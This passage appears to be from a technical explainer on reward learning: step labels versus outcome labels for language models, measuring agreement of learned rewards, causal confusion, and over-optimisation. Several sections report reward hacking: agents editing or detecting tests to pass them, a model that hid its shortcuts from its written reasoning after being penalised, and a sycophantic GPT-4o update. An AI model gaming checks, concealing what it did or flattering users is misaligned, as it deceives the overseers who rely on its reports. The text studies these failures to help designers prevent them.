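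$$c_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ with the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

The learner can use this fraction as a *soft label*. A *hard label* instead counts the step as good if at least one continuation succeeds.

Continuing a solution several times from every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses a binary search to reduce it. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and the program next tests the middle of that half. A wrong solution with 16 steps needs four tests instead of 16.

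Wang and colleagues used their labels to train a small language model, Mistral-7B. Its accuracy on school word problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On harder problems, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for the outcome reward model. When they checked 160 steps by hand, the best hard labels were right for 86% of them. The hard labels became less accurate with more than four continuations per step.

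For example, suppose a step is wrong, but the second model corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by chance in 10% of its continuations. The step counts as good if at least one continuation succeeds, which happens 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is correct but only 5% of continuations reach the answer, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the step counts as bad.

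These labels measure a step's *value*, the chance of success from that point, as RUDDER's predictions do. A correct step can still have a low value if the rest of the problem is hard. Jia and colleagues proved that using the value directly as a reward can lead to a suboptimal policy, whereas rewarding each step by its advantage does not.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared several sources of step labels. They tested each resulting reward model on finding the first mistake in a solution (with a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions) and on choosing the best of eight solutions:

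| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first mistake | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's judgement, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, from Lightman and colleagues | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

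The model trained on human labels was best at finding mistakes, although those labels covered the fewest solutions. The model trained on continuations from the new data was best at choosing answers, but no model beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. The test of choosing answers counts only final answers, so a reward model is not penalized for accepting a right answer with bad reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models only solutions of that kind, the model trained on human labels found the mistake in 38.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on the labels of Wang and colleagues.

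To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the continuation labels and the judging model's labels put the first mistake in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this data found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels.

### Training on checked answers alone

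For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek instead based the reward on programs that checked the final answer and the format of the response. It used no learned reward model of either kind, because it had found that large-scale training with one leads to *reward hacking*, in which the language model earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well.

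The team had tried process reward models early on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, the team dropped them because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The reward model would also have needed repeated retraining. The finished model matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so outcome labels alone can greatly improve a capable model's reasoning.

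This success depended on reliable checks that were easy to run and on an enormous number of attempts, and a user who scores drives can provide neither. A reward model fitted to 300 scores is the kind of learned reward that DeepSeek avoided, and training against it for a long time carries the same risk.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Outcome labels can also train a model to judge steps if the model has to write out its checks. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward. Training compares several judgements of the same solution and reinforces everything written in those with a correct prediction. This makes careful checking more common if it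 leads to better predictions.

Training on only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2 on the same test of finding the first mistake. A related model improved from 63.8 to 77.7. Two earlier methods that use only outcome labels scored 45.3 and 41.5 with that second model as their base, despite training on 197,000 solutions. The second model's improvement depended on the written reasoning, as training raised its score by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without it.

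The 85.2 is also far above the 56.5 for human labels, but the model trained on human labels was older, so this comparison doesn't show that outcome labels are better. The improvement also hardly helped the 4-billion-parameter model choose answers. Picking from eight solutions, it chose correctly 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ what the model has already worked out before it starts writing. Then

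$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how many bits of information the written reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to an error rate of $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit) and the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

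Even a positive bound doesn't guarantee that the reasoning locates the mistake. Reasoning consisting only of the word "wrong" would reveal that some step had probably failed, which counts as information about the steps. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

The bound and the experiments point to four conditions under which the method weakens:

- The model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, for example because wrong answers tend to look different.
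- Training fails to improve the outcome predictions.
- The steps don't settle the outcome, as when an agent fails because it never took a necessary action.
- The model is too weak to check steps in writing.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. Outcome accuracy alone would not have revealed this decline. A version of the model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the responses get shorter, but someone still has to label some steps to confirm that the step judgements are sound.

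### When a session lasts for hours

METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed 50% of the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The limit was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent may need less time than a person, but its session can still contain hundreds of tool calls.

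Giving such a session a single score is easy only if the person doesn't need to watch it. Suppose a session has 400 tool calls, and a person takes 20 seconds to read and judge each one. Labelling every step would take over two hours, while trying out the finished program might take ten minutes. A user who scores a 30-second drive has seen everything the car did, but a user who only tries the program has seen just the result, so the score contains no information about faults that the result doesn't show.

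When even the result takes too long to judge, labelling the parts takes less effort than scoring the whole. Uesato and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a model to summarise whole books. Judging a summary of an entire book would have taken too long, because people would have had to know the book. They instead judged summaries of short passages, which the model then combined into longer ones.

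Marking the first mistake also works less well for agents. In a mathematical solution, everything after the first mistake is usually worthless, but an agent can run a command that fails, read the error message and recover. Fan and colleagues note that agents may fail because of missing actions, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, and there is no step to label when the agent never took the action.

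They also tested their method on finding the first faulty response in agent sessions, where it helped less than in mathematics. The three models' average accuracies, which had ranged from 41.5% to 43.7%, rose to between 45.0% and 49.1%. One model's accuracy on question-answering sessions fell from 56.8% to 53.6%. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but automatic step labels of this quality would mislead a learner about half the time.

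Even an accurate judge can make several mistakes over a long session. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will raise about four false alarms in a session of 400 sound steps, and 98% of such sessions will contain at least one. A practical compromise is to divide the session at natural checkpoints, such as a working feature or a finished draft, and have a person score each part. Ten scores at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, and each would cover about 40 tool calls instead of 400. As with segments of a drive, each part should be long enough to show a complete piece of work.

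### When users reward flattery

A user who rates a conversation has read all of it, but the rating may reflect how pleasant it was rather than how useful. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that an assistant trained to maximise overall satisfaction might push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

A simpler version of this problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

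Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action separately removes the incentive to manipulate users over time, because a later change in a user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for an earlier action. This protects against slow influence but not against immediate flattery. ChatGPT's users were already rating single replies, and a flattering reply can earn an immediate thumbs-up. Dividing a conversation's score among its turns, as *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* does, wouldn't help either, because the flattering turns would receive the credit. It matters more who judges and what they look for, since a user can tell whether a reply was pleasant, but checking whether it was true requires someone who knows the subject.

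### Penalties that hide the fault

An outcome score can reward a good-looking result that the agent reached badly. For example, if the reward depends on a program passing its tests, an agent can earn it by changing the tests. Step labels seem to solve this, and Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

However, training can change how a model describes its work in its written reasoning without changing the work itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning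 alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The danger depends on how developers use the step labels. Lightman and colleagues used them to choose among finished solutions and did not train the language model on them, so it could not learn from them to hide its mistakes. In Google's case, the penalty changed the model that wrote the reasoning. Mathematical reasoning also leaves less room for concealment when the answer depends on every written line, although Uesato and colleagues caution that even there the text may not reflect the model's internal calculations.

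Tool calls are a safer target for penalties than written reasoning, because software records actions such as deleting a failing test whether or not the agent mentions them. Penalties on actions can also miss cheating, since an agent penalised for deleting tests may learn to write code that detects a test and returns the expected answer. A designer can catch some of these cases by reading the agent's reasoning, provided that training has not penalised the agent for disclosing them.

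## Checking that the agent learned what was meant

Before someone accepts or rejects the trained agent, a designer can run four checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Each has its own sign of failure, which also helps the designer decide what to ask the user next.

### Does the learned reward rank new runs as the user does?

Before training, the designer sets aside some scored runs, such as 60 out of 300. The learned reward function later predicts a return for each of them, and the designer compares the order of the predictions with the order of the scores. *Kendall's rank correlation* measures the agreement by counting pairs:

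| Run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Predicted return | 3.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

Five runs form ten pairs. The predictions reverse two of them (A and B, D and E) and agree with the user on the other eight, so the correlation is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and random orders average 0. Five runs are too few for a real test, because a random order gives 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. With 60 runs, a random order rarely exceeds 0.2.

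Users often give several runs the same score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* therefore uses a version that allows for ties, called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in opposite orders, $X$ the number tied only in the predictions and $Y$ the number tied only in the user's scores. If the user had given D and E the same score, the coefficient would be $(8-1)/\sqrt{9 \times 10} = 0.74$.

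In a small grid game, coefficients from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200 runs. With 25 runs, the correlation rose to 0.93. The samples deliberately mixed poor, middling and good runs. In the paper's user study, practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient and 65% of the time when they saw only the functions. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's measure of success, so it contained no human error.

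A fairly high coefficient can also hide a dangerous mistake. The same paper gives an example in which a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function ranks the other five of the six pairs of options as they would, which gives a coefficient of 0.67, but the pair it reverses determines whether the car accepts a 10% risk of crashing. The designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as how many.

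### How much agreement is possible?

No reward function can consistently predict scores that the user would not repeat, so the user's consistency limits how well the predictions can match the scores. The designer can measure that consistency with the same coefficient. The user who earlier scored six runs twice put 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order both times, which gives a coefficient of 0.87, even though the second scores were a point lower on average.

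Many people are less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

The ceiling for a model is somewhat higher than the repeat rate, because only one of the two orders being compared contains the user's errors. If each choice independently has an 80% chance of matching the user's real preference, two choices agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, while a perfect model agrees with 80% of the choices. The check fails if the reward function agrees with the user clearly less often than the user's repeats agree with each other. A result far above the ceiling is also suspicious, because it may mean that test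 runs got into the training data.

Scores may be less repeatable than comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people who judged translations had an average self-consistency of 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for five-point scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) asked raters to watch a robot move among people and score each whole run on a slider. Five of the runs appeared twice to check each rater's consistency. Of the 34 raters who completed all the control questions, the researchers excluded eight for very low self-consistency and six more for disagreeing with the group. Excluding raters who disagree with the group makes sense for a shared standard of robot manners, but not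 for a personal preference, where the user's opinion is the standard.

### Does it reward the right thing?

Passing the ranking check is weak evidence that the agent will behave well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions that ranked new runs almost perfectly but still produced useless agents. They attribute this to *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

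A program compared simulated runs using each task's true reward. The reward function learned from 52,326 comparisons, and the researchers tested it on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other runs. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
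| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the failing agent a higher return than the successful one. The failures therefore came from the reward function rather than the training algorithm.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. Faster rotation had gone with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the agent spun far faster than any recorded example. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In most recorded runs the spoon approached from the front, so the reward function learned to reward moving it further back, when it should have rewarded moving it closer to the mouth.

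To catch such mistakes, the designer can edit a run so that one suspected cause changes and the rest stays the same. Suppose a user gives one point per step in the third lane, and the car always drove fast when it was there. Three reward functions then fit the scores equally well, but edited drives of ten steps separate them:

| Drive | Rewards the lane | Rewards speed | Splits the credit | User's score |
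|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third lane, fast (original) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third lane, slow | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Second lane, fast | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The check fails if an edit changes the prediction but not the user's score, or the other way round. The user has to score the edited drives too, because they may care about speed after all. If a single score has a random error of 0.45 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.64, so one edited drive can reveal a five-point mistake but not a one-point mistake.

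Scripting a new drive in the simulator is safer than changing numbers in a recording. Slowing the car also changes the traffic it meets, so an empty road makes a cleaner test. Some tests change the surroundings instead. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes agents in the game CoinRun that learned to run to the right because the coin was always on that side. Moving the coin would show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running right.

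The designer needs to suspect a cause before testing it. Tien and colleagues found possible causes with *saliency maps*, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. In the feeding task, moving the spoon back should raise the predicted reward until the spoon passes the mouth, then lower it. The map showed that moving the spoon back raised the predicted reward throughout.

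### Do the user's scores rise with the predictions?

Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward function overrates, so it often produces behaviour that no earlier run contained. The next check is to save the agent at several points in training and have the user score new runs from each version. The results might look like this:

| Point in training | Average predicted score | Average score from the user |
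|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| One quarter | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Halfway | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| End | 9.4 | 5.1 |

In the second half of training, the predictions rise while the user's scores fall. The agent is exploiting errors in the reward function, which is known as *over-optimisation*. The designer should go back to the halfway version, or to the quarter-way version, which scored almost as well and stayed closer to the original behaviour.

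Scoring 20 thirty-second runs from each of the four versions takes about 45 minutes. If scores for runs by the same version have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of 0.63. So the drop at the end is probably real, while the gain from 6.4 to 6.6 could be due to chance. The runs should again be shuffled.

The decline can start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model for legal reasoning that was trained on a proxy reward, used as a stand-in for correctness. Over the first 45 of 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. On a larger test, accuracy fell 43 percentage points by the end of training. Meanwhile, the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a user who judged them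 by appearance could have missed the decline.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the usual pattern in language models, with a large reward model standing in for people. As training moved the model away from its starting point, true quality first rose with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of data. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

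$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training cannot raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 300 comparisons to 3,000 raises it by about 17%.

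In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as the theory predicts, even when random errors had changed a third of the labels. A reward model again supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The formula also assumes that the designer chooses the comparisons before knowing anything about the answers, so it doesn't limit the gain from asking about doubtful cases.

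Agreement among several reward models cannot replace new scores from the user. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors. It proposes making checks against a trusted standard part of training, and finds that frequent checks curb exploitation of these errors.

### Does one good result hide a bad one?

The user's overall score can rise even as one part of the behaviour gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robots that learned from visual reward models completed the task more often, but that one kind of failure also became more common.

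The designer should therefore measure the original task and the user's preference separately, and set a minimum for each before seeing the results. In the highway experiment, if the steps in the third lane were added to the task score, the agent that followed only the lane preference would score higher than the speed-trained agent, 60.3 to 51.2, even though it crashed far more often.

Muslimani and colleagues reported four measures when they taught agents driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The timid agents had fewer collisions, left the track less often and tried to overtake less than agents trained on the default reward. They also finished in significantly worse positions. A user may accept worse finishes in exchange for cautious driving, but a single score for timidity would not have shown them. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than the default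 agents, without significantly more overtaking attempts or better finishes.

Detecting rare failures takes far more runs than a person can watch. A car that crashes in 7% of drives has a 23% chance of completing 20 drives without a crash. A program can count crashes over hundreds of simulated drives while the user judges only what the program can't measure. If 300 drives pass without a crash, the true crash rate is probably below 1%.

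### Choosing the next label

More whole-run scores are not always the best response to a failed check:

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| The user's repeated scores disagree | Unclear standards | Clearer examples for the scale, or comparisons |
| The user is consistent, but the predictions rank new runs badly | Too few or too similar runs | More whole-run scores, from more varied runs |
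| An edit changes the prediction but not the user's score | Two causes that occur together | Scores for more edited runs, or a direct question such as "Does speed matter to you?" |
| Predictions rise while the user's scores fall | Exploitation of the reward function | Scores for the new runs, plus segment or step labels where the predicted reward is highest |
| The preference improves and the task gets worse | Too much weight on the preference | A choice between drives that trade one for the other |

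Asking a user directly what they look for can help more than collecting thousands of labels. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, a larger network and perfect labels, but none of these produced an agent that could scratch. Performance rose drastically when they added one input that showed whether the robot had just made a scratching movement. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. A user's explanation can help the designer make such changes, and the designer can use edited runs to test whether the explanation matches the user's scores.

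The standard remedy for over-optimisation is to add scores for the new agent's runs. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Tien and colleagues repeated the cycle 50 times, adding comparisons with ten new runs each time, and the agent still performed poorly. Their test, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that new labels help little if the reward function lacks the right inputs or the old data outweighs the new.

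Evidence on combining kinds of feedback is also mixed. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used a program to simulate six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions. A description gave a value to a group of similar states and actions, much like an answer to "How good is driving in this lane?" Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best and still worked well when the feedback contained errors, although the researchers note that both are hard to collect from people.

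Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of label and averaged the models' predictions. On the simulated cheetah, the result matched the best single kind. On a two-legged walker, it was no better than the average result of the six kinds used alone. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds work better together than all six. These findings support adding a particular kind of label to resolve a particular doubt, but not collecting every kind by default.

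After each change, the designer has to repeat the checks on new runs, because choices based on the old runs make the results on them look too good. If the same check still fails after several rounds, the reward function may be missing information that the user relies on. In the feeding task, an agent trained with a reward function whose inputs left out the food brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. When the inputs included the food, success rose to 97%.
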